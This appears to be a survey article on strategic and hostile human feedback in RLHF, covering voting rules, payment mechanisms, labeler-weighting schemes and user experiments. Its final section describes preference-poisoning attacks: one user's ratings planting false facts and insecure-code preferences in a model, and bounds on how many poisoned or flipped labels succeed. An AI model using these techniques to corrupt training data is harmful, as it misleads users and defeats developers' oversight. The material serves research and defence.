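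Fickinger and colleagues relate this to Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. Ordinary RLHF comparisons are like the anonymous tweets, because a labeler who picks the worse of two answers faces no consequences except through the choice's effect on the trained model.

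Even honest demonstrations can leave out information the robot needs. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person would choose it when working alone. Fickinger and colleagues therefore also propose that the robot help each person repeatedly, but carry out each option only once per person. After getting their favourite, people have a reason to ask for their second choice. A person's first request earns that option one point, their second earns half a point and their third earns a third of a point. This gives the middle option half a point from each person instead of none. Half the time, the robot picks an option with probability proportional to its total points, and otherwise it picks one uniformly at random.

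## Rules and payments that reward honest feedback

A developer who wants honest feedback can use a voting rule under which lying never helps, charge people for their influence, or score their answers against other evidence. A voting rule requires people to report only which option they prefer, but it ignores how strongly they prefer it. Payments account for strength of preference, but the developer must measure it in money and be able to collect the payments. Scoring requires evidence to check answers against, and it can penalise honest people with unusual preferences.

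### Describing a model by its effects on people

Wojtowicz and colleagues treat a model's work as a series of questions, each with two possible answers. Let α be the features of the first answer minus those of the second, θₙ the weights that person n puts on the features, and p the chance that the model gives the first answer. Compared with a model that flips a coin, person n gains

average of (θₙ · α) × (p − ½)

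over the questions the model will face. The weights are the same for every question, so they come out of the average, and the gain becomes

θₙ · ψ, where ψ = average of α × (p − ½)

The list of numbers ψ is the model's impact vector. Suppose half the questions offer a polite answer and a blunt one, and the other half offer a detailed answer and a brief one. The two answers differ by 2 units on that feature. A model that always picks the polite answer and picks the detailed one 75% of the time has the impact vector (0.5, 0.25). Someone with weights of 3 on politeness and 1 on detail gains 1.75, while someone with weights of −1 and 2 gains nothing.

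Each person's gain is a weighted sum of the entries in ψ, so a model whose impact lies halfway between those of two others gives everyone the average of their gains from those two. Averaging two models' parameters doesn't do this, since p is a logistic function of the parameters. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each achievable impact has parameters that produce it, except for the most extreme impacts, which a model can only approach. A designer can therefore choose an impact first and then look for a model that produces it. To do this, the designer must know each person's weights and the mix of questions, and the features must capture what people care about.

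### Menus and votes

In this framework, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it amounts to offering each person a menu of impacts, determined by the other people's reports, and selecting the item that the person's own report ranks highest. Lying can't help, because it can only replace the person's favorite item with another from the same menu. Conversely, any strategyproof rule has such a menu, consisting of every impact the person could obtain by varying their report. An honest report must yield the person's favorite of these, or they could gain by lying.

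In the rating example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people give a 6 and the third favours a 3. If the ratings are averaged, the third person's menu of possible results runs from 4 to 7.3. Reporting honestly gives 5, but the third person would prefer 4. If the median is used, the result is 6 whatever the third person reports.

The theorem doesn't determine which menus are worth offering. One useful family of rules holds a separate vote on each question, using people's reported weights to infer which answer each person prefers. The vote can be decided by simple majority or by any other rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote is decisive. Each vote affects only one question and the gains add up across questions, so reporting honestly is the best strategy on every question.

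This avoids the assumption behind Kleine Buening and colleagues' median rule, that a policy can set every feature independently. In the example where that assumption failed, option b wins a direct vote against option a by two to one without anyone lying. But b has the lower total value, so although the vote removes the reason to lie, it produces the same loss as the first labeler's lie did.

The restriction to two answers matters because, with three or more, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem can apply even to a vote on a single question. A chatbot can write a vast number of different replies, so the result fits a system that chooses between two drafts better than one that writes freely.

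### Letting a random person decide

Random dictatorship, one of these voting rules, draws a person at random for each question and gives the answer that person prefers. A developer doesn't have to run the lottery, because a single model that varies its answers can match the lottery's average effect on everyone, either exactly or as closely as desired.

If nobody's utility is ever negative, the rule guarantees k people an expected total welfare of at least 1/k of the best possible total. Let Mᵢ be the most that person i could get from any policy. With probability 1/k the rule picks person i, who then gets Mᵢ, while the others get at least 0. The expected total is therefore at least (M₁ + … + Mₖ)/k. The best possible total is at most M₁ + … + Mₖ, because no policy can give anyone more than their own maximum.

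Random dictatorship's welfare guarantee depends on where the welfare scale puts zero. Suppose one person gains 10 from answer A and loses 10 from answer B, compared with a coin flip between them, while each of nine others loses 1 from A and gains 1 from B. The total is 1 for A and −1 for B. Random dictatorship follows one randomly chosen person, so it picks A 10% of the time and its average total is −0.8, which is worse than the coin flip. If we instead set each person's worse answer to 0, the totals become 20 and 18, and the average total is 18.2, or 91% of the best total. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to the coin flip and prove that random dictatorship has no worst-case guarantee on that scale.

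Ordinary pooled RLHF comes close to this rule but isn't strategyproof when labels are noisy. Suppose one of ten labelers prefers A by a gap of 1, and so would honestly pick it 73% of the time. If they pick it every time instead, a model that answers with the predicted probabilities gives A 2.7 percentage points more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeler in this setting always gains by exaggerating their weights and gains more by exaggerating further, so no amount of exaggeration is optimal.

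If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, pooled RLHF becomes random dictatorship. The labels are no longer noisy, so they no longer carry information about how much people care. In the ten-person example, honest noisy labels lead the model to answer A 21% of the time, because the nine people with weak preferences sometimes pick it. Full exaggeration lowers this to 10%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss from random dictatorship by fitting weights to real people's choices in four datasets. In the first, people chose between kidney patients who differed in features such as years of waiting and expected life-years gained. In the second, 19 people involved in a food charity chose which organisations should get donations. In the third, 2,387 annotators compared chatbot responses. The fourth contained trolley problems from Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose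 whom a vehicle should spare.

| Choices | Average lead of the majority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

The losses are shares of the best achievable gain over a coin flip, and they are larger where people disagree more. They apply to random dictatorship, and another strategyproof rule may lose much less. If a question splits people 80–20 and everyone has the same stake, a majority vote achieves the whole gain, while random dictatorship achieves 60% of it. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test majority voting. They also assumed the recorded choices were sincere, so the tests don't show whether either rule would change how people answer.

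Both random dictatorship and the rule that maximises total welfare left some annotators in the chatbot data worse off than a coin flip would have. The paper proposes a minimum level of welfare for everyone. The optimisation enforces this minimum by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it, which could give others a reason to pretend that they would too.

### Charging people for their influence

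Payments can make people reveal how much they care. The best-known method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their participation causes everyone else. Suppose three people report what two versions of a shared assistant are worth to them in dollars.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 10 |
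| Total | 60 | 50 |

The mechanism picks A. Without person 1 it would have picked B, which is worth 50 to the other two, so person 1 pays 50 and has a net gain of 10. The other two don't change the outcome, so they pay nothing. If person 2 claimed that B was worth 55, the mechanism would pick B and charge person 2 the amount the others lose by getting B instead of A. That charge is 60 − 10 = 50, which is 10 more than B is really worth to person 2.

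Honest reporting is in each person's interest here because their payoff is their own true value plus the others' reported value, minus an amount their report can't affect. The mechanism maximises the total reported value, so each person does best by reporting their true value.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The company maximises the total reported value minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without charges, groups can usually gain by lying. For example, a group that sees some value in every response, but not equal value, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite.

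The company charges each group the highest total everyone else could have reached without it, minus their total under the trained model. Both totals include the penalty. Each group then does best by reporting honestly, including about its size, and an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. Sun and colleagues also prove that, for common penalties such as KL, any other charge that makes honesty best differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect.

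If each reward is measured with an error of at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its rewards. Computation is a bigger problem, because calculating each group's charge requires another training run without that group. The company could compare against saved checkpoints instead, but these depend on the group's report, so the honesty guarantee no longer strictly holds. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the incentive to report honestly, but the company may end up paying some groups.

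Sun and colleagues tested the charges on versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. A group could get a model it valued more by exaggerating its own size or playing down the other group's preferences, but the charge always outweighed the benefit. The finding that misreporting could get a group a better model is the more informative one, because the theorem already guarantees that no group can gain by misreporting, after charges, when the best model is chosen exactly from a fixed set. To save computation, the researchers chose the best model from a finite set of blends, so the guarantee applied.

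VCG can lose its guarantee that honesty is the best strategy when the chosen outcome is only approximately optimal, and training a language model rarely finds the exact optimum. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) avoids this problem with an auction called MOSAIC, in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply. The system generates several candidate replies and picks one at random, giving better odds to replies that the advertisers value and that the original chatbot would be likely to write.

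Suppose a chatbot has two candidate replies that would be equally likely without an advertiser's influence, and the advertiser values the first at 1 and the second at 0. When τ, the weight on staying close to the original chatbot, is 1, an honest report raises the first reply's chance to 73%. The advertiser pays 0.11 and has an average net gain of 0.62. Claiming a value of 3 would raise the chance to 95%, but the payment would rise to 0.50 and the net gain would fall to 0.45.

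An honest advertiser's gain is a convex function of its values, with a slope equal to the chance of each reply. If the advertiser lies, its gain is instead the height, at its true values, of the tangent drawn at its false report. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so lying can't increase the advertiser's gain. This holds for any set of candidates, however far they are from the best possible replies. In 1,250 simulated runs, twenty candidates were enough to come close to the ideal distribution, using about as much computation as five ordinary queries.

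Soumalias and colleagues can't guarantee that every advertiser gains by joining their auction, because a reply that suits one advertiser may hurt another, even one that stays out. Labelers are in a similar position if they have to use the shared model whether or not they help train it.

### When charging isn't possible

Developers usually pay labelers rather than charge them, but they could deduct the charge from a fixed fee, since a fixed amount doesn't change anyone's incentives. Valuing the outcome in money is harder. Comparisons show how large a reward gap is relative to the noise in a person's choices, which may be a poor guide to what they would pay. If the system assumes that a unit of reward is worth $1 to everyone, a labeler who values it at $5 gains by exaggerating. Even accurate dollar values would give more influence to people who can pay more.

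The mechanism in the three-person example also collects $50, and returning that money in a way that depends on people's reports could make lying worthwhile again. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) presents payments that always add up to zero, so no money is left over, for computers that train a shared model without a central server. In one example, ten participants estimate an average, and one can halve the distance between the result and its preferred value by multiplying its updates by 11. The payments don't remove every incentive to do this, but they keep the total gain finite however long training runs.

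Without payments, a developer can use a voting rule or add noise so that no single report has much effect on the result. Chen and Wang note that the noise makes the trained model less accurate. A developer might also train a neural network to find a rule that discourages lying. During training, a second search looks for profitable lies and penalises the network for them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that this search may miss the most profitable lies, so a rule can appear to discourage lying in training but fail against a more determined participant.

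### Weighting labelers by their record

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence itself as the reward. In each round, labelers report the probability that one response is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average. It later observes which response customers preferred and updates each labeler's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

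Here α is a step size. A labeler who believes the probability is 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. With 100 labelers and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.2. If one labeler reports honestly and another reports 100%, with these expected errors in every round, the honest labeler's expected weight at the end is nearly seven times the other's.

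The method's extra error compared with the best single labeler grows only as √T over T rounds, so the average per round goes to zero, which doesn't happen with equal weights. Hao and Duan also find that the median fails in their setting because labelers want the system to use their number, so they do best by guessing what the others will report.

This addresses strategic feedback only from labelers who want to maximize their total weight. Someone who wants a particular outcome could build up weight honestly and then lie in the last round, when there is no future weight to lose. The method also treats labelers' disagreements as differing forecasts of what customers will prefer, so an honest labeler from a minority with different tastes would make large errors and lose influence. The simulations used randomly generated preferences, so they provide little evidence of how real labelers would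 respond.

### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction pays for answers that nobody can check later, by comparing labelers with one another. Paying people whenever they agree would reward everyone for always clicking the first response. A version that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013 prevents this by paying roughly

share of matching answers on the same comparisons − share of matching answers on different comparisons

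Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If the better response comes first half the time, honest answers to different comparisons match 50% of the time. An honest pair would earn the difference, about 0.23 per comparison. A labeler who clicks at random, or always clicks the first response, earns 0 on average. A labeler who reverses every answer while the other is honest earns −0.23.

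Peer prediction mainly discourages laziness, but it can also discourage strategic lies if the pay at stake is worth more to the labeler than influencing the model. It works badly for labelers with minority views. Suppose 80% of labelers share one taste and the other 20% have exactly the opposite taste. An honest minority labeler matches a random peer on 20% of comparisons and earns −0.3, but could earn 0.3 by pretending to share the majority's taste.

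### Filtering out careless users

Users who compare two replies in a chatbot have little reason to read them carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the replies with two models of different quality. If careful users prefer the stronger model's reply with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

½ + η × (μ − ½)

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user who clicks at random picks it in about 25. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness, η, and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. The choices alone can't separate η from μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or barely attentive with μ at 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate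 μ.

The test of the filter used 400 simulated users, whose attentive choices came from a reward model. Dropping the 20% of users who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point by 1 to 6 percentage points in four settings. When both replies came from the same model, the filter had no usable signal, and the win rate stayed at 59%. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

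The method addresses only carelessness. A user who answers carefully but gives false answers on one political topic would still look attentive, and the filter would keep those answers. An honest user who prefers the weaker model's style would look careless.

### Collusion and duplicate accounts

Most of these guarantees apply to a person who has one account and acts alone. Under random dictatorship with ten people, each person decides a tenth of the time. If one of them opens nine extra accounts, that person controls ten of the nineteen accounts and decides 53% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues' median rule has a similar weakness. If three labelers put weights of −2, −1 and 9 on a feature, the median is −1. Two extra accounts reporting 9 raise the median to 9, and the policy then maximises the feature instead of minimising it.

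Groups can also gain by trading votes. Suppose two people disagree on two questions, and each cares much more about a different one. Both gain if each agrees to vote for the other's choice on the question they care less about. But under a strategyproof rule, each does even better by breaking the agreement, so it is unlikely to last if votes are secret. Someone using duplicate accounts doesn't have this problem, because they control all the votes.

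VCG is especially vulnerable to collusion and duplicate accounts. In the three-person example, persons 2 and 3 could both claim that B is worth $61. B would then win even if either one dropped out, so neither would pay anything, and the total true value would fall from $60 to $50. Person 2 could do the same alone by opening a second account and claiming $61 from each. The charge that Sun and colleagues propose discourages a group from overstating its size, but it doesn't stop the group from registering as two groups.

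The weights in Hao and Duan's method depend only on each labeler's own accuracy, so labelers can't raise them by colluding. But weights start at 1 and can only fall. In the earlier example, the honest labeler's expected weight after 100 rounds is about 0.014, so a new account starting at 1 would have about 73 times as much influence. Giving newcomers a lower starting weight would reduce this advantage, but honest newcomers would also take longer to gain influence.

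Peer prediction can reward collusion more than honesty. If labelers agree to choose whichever response is longer, they always match on the same comparison and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5 instead of 0.23. Pairing accounts at random makes it less likely that members of a small group will be paired with each other, but people could all start choosing the longer response without talking to each other. Cai and Li's filter checks each account separately, so it would keep a hundred accounts with the same owner if they all seemed attentive.

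## An experiment on whether people shape their feedback strategically

Voting rules and payments are worth using only if people would otherwise shape their feedback to get what they want. The theory of misreporting labelers predicts that they would. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction on people using a music player.

### Naive and strategic users

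In their model, a platform recommends an item Z_t, such as a song, at each step t. The user responds with a behaviour B_t, such as listening for 50 seconds and pressing "like", and gets a payoff U(Z_t, B_t). A naive user does whatever is best at that moment:

B_t = the B that maximises U(Z_t, B)

A strategic user believes that an algorithm A turns past behaviour into future recommendations. This user picks a policy π for responding to recommendations so as to

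maximise over π: the average of U(Z_1, B_1) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

where the later recommendations depend on A and on what the user did earlier. The user acts on their belief about A, even if it is wrong. If T = 1, there are no later recommendations, and the strategic user behaves like the naive one.

Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but doesn't want a feed full of them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the video is worth 1 to this user. The next nine videos are worth 0.2 each if the algorithm classifies the user as liking cats, and 0.5 each otherwise.

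| What the user believes | Total if they watch without pressing "like" | Total if they skip |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time counts | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Only likes count | 5.5 | 4.5 |

A naive user watches the video in both cases, while a strategic user skips it in the first and watches it in the second. So if people are strategic, their behaviour should change with what they believe about the algorithm and with whether they expect further recommendations.

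### The music player

The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed 657 of them, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened to music in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. In both sessions, the player chose songs at random from hits in 16 genres, regardless of what participants did, and only the instructions varied.

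At the start, the researchers told a random half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their preferences and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study would be used to learn what music people in general like. In the first session, everyone was supposed to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, the researchers randomly gave each participant one of three messages. One said that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another said that it would give more weight to listening time, and the third gave no information about the algorithm.

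### What changed

In the second session, participants who thought that likes and dislikes counted most rated 11.7 songs on average, about 1.8 times as many as the 6.4 rated by those who thought that listening time counted most. The paper's abstract gives 1.9, apparently from the regression estimates. Compared with people who got no information, the first group rated 2.9 more songs and the second rated 3.0 fewer. The second group's lower number suggests that people already assume recommenders use likes, and make less effort to give them when something else seems to count more.

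The effect on listening time is less clear. A strategic listener who thinks listening time counts should stay longer on favourites and leave other songs sooner, which would make the times more varied. The times were somewhat more varied, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song than other participants. The expectation mostly made active people more active. Nearly the same share of each group gave at most one like (15% and 14%), but 17% of those expecting recommendations gave more than 20 ratings, compared with 6% of the others. A reward model trained on all the ratings would therefore give extra weight to the people who try hardest to influence it.

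These averages don't show that any rating was false. Someone who honestly rates more songs to get better recommendations is strategic in this model but isn't misreporting. The evidence of misreporting comes from participants' comments. One person hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear similar bands.

### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call experimenter demand. A participant who reads that their likes matter might press the like button just to be helpful. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't fully explain their results.

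First, people changed behaviour that the instructions hadn't mentioned. For example, the message about listening time reduced ratings. This is good evidence, although a helpful participant might also have concluded that the researchers no longer cared about ratings. The paper's other example is weaker. The paper reports that the likes message had a significant effect on how much listening times varied, but that result also had a p-value of 0.06.

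Second, the promise of recommendations changed all five outcomes, even though it didn't reveal which behaviours the researchers were tracking and nobody saw both versions of the instructions. But participants who were promised recommendations were also told that the study was testing an algorithm that learns from people's interactions. Someone eager to help might give such an algorithm more to learn from, even if they didn't care about the recommendations.

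The third reason is that age groups reacted differently. Expecting recommendations raised quick skips by 5.6 among participants under 35 and by 1.3 among older ones. Older participants increased their ratings more, but only the difference in skips was significant. Younger and older people may simply have different ideas about how to be helpful.

Under the model, people who expect no recommendations have no reason to care how the algorithm learns, so a sharper test is whether the messages mainly affect those who do expect them. Cen and colleagues found that the messages changed ratings by about the same proportion in both groups. They call this surprising, and suggest that people who wanted good recommendations relied on likes whatever the message said. That could explain why these people rated more songs, but not why people with nothing to gain reacted to the messages. Those people may have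 been following habits from other platforms or trying to help the researchers. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a fairly large difference between the groups. On the regression's logarithmic scale, the likes message had an effect of 0.24, and the estimated difference between the groups was −0.03 with a standard error of 0.19.

The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that people's beliefs about an algorithm change their recorded behaviour, and weaker evidence that people change their behaviour to get better recommendations. The first finding alone is a problem for training a reward model, because ratings given to please the researchers also depend on what people think the system uses.

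### What people do on their own platforms

After the sessions, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough. ChatGPT classified the answers, and the share it labelled strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten separate runs. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report some.

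The reasons people gave were mostly about getting better recommendations. Some liked mediocre songs by a favourite artist to keep that artist in their feed. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want too many similar ones, or used a separate account to open links from friends. One person deliberately liked and disliked the wrong videos on YouTube, but did so to get more variety.

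Unlike the deceptive followers in the Stackelberg games, these users mostly share the platform's goal of good recommendations. Their feedback can still mislead the platform, which may interpret a thumbs-up as "I enjoyed this" when the user meant "more like this".

### Feedback that depends on its use

In the cat video example, a platform that tracks viewing time would record a skip and infer that the user dislikes cats. If it then announced that only likes would count, the same user would start watching cat videos. A reward fitted to the earlier data would predict the wrong behaviour, although the user's tastes hadn't changed.

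Cen and colleagues describe a similar problem when a platform tests a new algorithm. Users may press "like" more often because they like the new recommendations less and are trying to correct them, but the platform will probably conclude that they prefer the new recommendations.

This goes beyond the dependence modeled in PARL, because a strategic person may judge the same pair differently if they believe their answer will have a different effect. Neither collecting all comparisons from a fixed policy nor collecting more data under the old algorithm would prevent this. A developer would need new feedback after each change that people notice, or an experiment that measures how people's answers vary with their beliefs.

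### Paying to teach an AI fairness

Unlike the music study, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) measured what people would give up to influence an algorithm. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. Those who believed their choices would train an AI they would meet later rejected more offers of $3 or less.

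In a second experiment, people rejected low offers about as often when only others would meet the AI as when they would meet it themselves. They were willing to shape its behaviour with no benefit to themselves, although they gave up very little. Participants received 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same shift across five experiments. People who had trained an AI also kept rejecting more offers in a later session, after learning that their answers would no longer train anything. Asking the same people again may therefore not show a developer how people behave when they aren't training an AI.

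The shift does not seem to come from careful calculation. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would respond to offers in a later session. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later, but they still rejected unfair ones. Payments like those in the VCG mechanism might therefore not stop people who would give up money to teach a system what they think is right.

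### From listeners to labelers

No published experiment seems to have asked people to compare a language model's answers, given them a stake in the model trained on those comparisons, and had a way to detect misreporting. The closest studies of labelers examine other influences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training people and changing the questions they answer can bring their preferences closer to the model that a reward-learning algorithm assumes. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, so they probably weren't using those preferences to steer the model.

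Chatbot users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down are the most similar to the music listeners, since they choose when to give feedback. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, 76% of whom had used these buttons. That share is probably higher than among ChatGPT users in general, because recruitment partly targeted people who gave feedback. Only the 152 who had also written comments were asked about their motives. Their most common motive was to contribute to AI development, followed by commenting on their own use of ChatGPT, reporting bugs and suggesting features. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. The list didn't include making the model's answers suit one's own tastes, so the survey doesn't measure how many people were trying to do that.

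Paid labelers differ from both groups. They have to answer every comparison, so they can change which response they choose but not how much feedback they give, as the listeners did. Each labeler also has little influence on the model and may never use it, which weakens the selfish reason to misreport. But the ultimatum experiments suggest that people may shape an AI even when they won't benefit.

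It also isn't always clear whose preferences labelers should report. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles they can have.

| Model | What labelers provide | How developers can check the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' judgement, applied to new cases | Agreement with the designers or other labelers |
| Evidence | Information about facts or a community's views | Agreement between labelers, for facts only |
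| Authority | Decisions on behalf of the public | Neither kind of agreement |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as mainly extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured labeler applicants who agreed with their judgements. Labelers in this role who sincerely report their own tastes are still doing the job wrong. Checking labels against the designers' answers may also catch labelers who try to steer the model.

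Under the authority model, the developer wants labelers' own views and expects disagreement, so Coyne advises against both kinds of check. But people who represent the public on a contested question are likely to care about the result, so the checks are least suitable where people may be most tempted to misreport. Coyne adds that instructions for this role can refer to how the developer will use the answers. The music experiment suggests that such information can itself change what people do.

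Instructions often leave labelers' role unclear. Coyne points out that labelers told to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. A labeler who chooses a response they dislike might be trying to steer the model or guessing what the company wants. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying both the instructions and what labelers stand to gain from the trained model.

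## Hostile ratings in training data and on public leaderboards

The people in the music experiment rated songs to get better recommendations. A hostile user could instead rate a chatbot's replies to make it repeat a falsehood to other users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could do this just by writing prompts and giving replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as any user can.

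### What one user's ratings can do

The researchers used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and made up facts about things that don't exist, such as a jungle animal. They trained the model on 2,000 rated replies, 200 rated by the hostile user and 1,800 from a public feedback dataset. The hostile user chose what to ask and how to rate each reply, but the model wrote the replies. The researchers trained the model with KTO, which Williams and colleagues had also used with their simulated users.

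Each test question had one correct answer and one planted answer. The model gave the planted answer the higher probability on 5% of questions before training. After training, it did so on 51% with one form of the attack and 65% with another. An attacker with direct access to the dataset, who could also write the replies, reached 97%. Random answers would score about 50%, so the 51% result may only mean that the model no longer favored the correct answer. The 65% result is better evidence that it had learned the planted one. Scores on a short test of general knowledge changed little, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the attack.

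A second experiment planted false but plausible financial news, such as a sudden stock market crash, and varied the amount of data.

| Honest examples | Planted answer preferred, no hostile examples | Planted answer preferred, 1,000 hostile examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

The extra 8,000 honest examples cut the hostile share of the data from 33% to 9%, but the attack's success fell by only 12 percentage points. The honest examples were about other subjects, and the model had already trained on the dataset they came from, so they did little to counteract the false news. Honest ratings of replies about the same events might have helped more.

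Hilel and colleagues also made the model favour code with a security flaw. When 40% of the data was hostile, it preferred the flawed version in 53% of cases, up from at most 3% before. A later version of *LLM Hypnosis*, for the ICLR 2026 conference, reports that the effects persist when direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces KTO.

All of this took place in a simulated pipeline, where the researchers assembled the data and trained the model themselves, without a company's filters or its volume of feedback. One user would rarely supply a tenth of the ratings on a popular service. But few people rate anything. In Meta's test of its chatbot, users gave a heart to about 0.10% of replies, so a thousand hostile hearts would equal the number given to about a million ordinary replies. Nobody has shown whether a thousand hostile ratings would still work among millions of honest ones.

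### How many false labels an attack takes

Suppose again that labelers compared A and B 100 times and chose A 73 times. An attacker who wants the reward model to treat the two as equal must add 46 false votes for B. With 1,000 honest comparisons in the same proportion, the attacker must add 460. An attacker who can change existing labels needs half as many flips, 23 or 230, because each flip removes a vote from A and gives it to B.

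*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first kind of attack, in which someone adds comparisons to make the learner adopt a target policy. They assume the attacker knows everything about the learner and can invent any pair of responses. They prove that an attack can succeed with a number of false comparisons that grows in proportion to the amount of honest data.

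This is an upper bound, so a smaller attack might also work. Their only lower bound, which is for DPO, gets weaker as the honest dataset grows and eventually falls to zero. The number of false comparisons needed also depends on how strongly the honest data push training away from the target policy. If the honest data already lead to that policy, the attacker needs none. Data on unrelated subjects push training away from it very little, which fits the false-news experiment.

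DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, and the policy itself supplies the reward. The implied reward of a response y is

τ × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀ is the reference policy and τ is the weight of the KL penalty. A response therefore has a high implied reward if training has made it more likely than it was at the start. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two implied rewards into the probability of the labeler's recorded choice, and training adjusts π to raise that probability.

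Nika and colleagues find that the further the target policy is from the reference policy, the better DPO resists an attack compared with RLHF that uses a separate reward model. But this comparison is informative only if that distance is large or the honest dataset is small. For example, with 10,000 honest pairs and a regularisation weight of 1, the two policies' parameters must be more than 50 apart, a distance that can change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰.

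Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study flipped labels in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. Let p be the probability that the current policy gives to the recorded choice. During DPO training, the comparison pushes the policy towards that choice with a strength proportional to 1 − p. If an attacker flips the label, the comparison pushes the policy away from that choice with a strength proportional to p. The flip therefore changes the push by (1 − p) + p = 1 unit at every stage of training.

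This makes the damage easy to add up. In the example with 73 votes for A and 27 for B, a policy that treats the two as equal has p = ½ for every comparison. The honest data push it towards A with a net strength of 73 × ½ − 27 × ½ = 23 units, and 23 flips cancel that. More generally, to reach a target policy exactly, an attacker needs

number of flips ≥ G / (2τ)

where G is the size of the honest data's total push at the target policy. The 2 appears because the theory limits each response's list of features to a length of 1, so the features of two responses can differ by at most 2. A developer worried about a particular target can use this bound to certify that a given number of flips can't reach it.

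Flips can't reach every target, because the attacker can only flip comparisons already in the dataset. Finding the smallest set of flips that works is NP-hard in general, but this offers limited protection because an attacker can settle for an approximate solution. The results cover log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt. In a large language model, by contrast, the effect of a flip generally changes during training.

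### Attacks while the system is still learning

In online RLHF, the learner requests new comparisons as it goes. Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, consider an attacker who can intercept the answers and make every behaviour outside a target policy look worthless. The learner then moves towards the target, where the attacker has nothing left to change. Ignoring logarithms, the total number of altered answers is at most proportional to

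d² / ε²

where d measures how complicated the possible reward functions are and ε is how close to optimal the learned policy must be. Halving ε multiplies the bound by four. Again, this is an upper bound, so a cheaper attack may exist.

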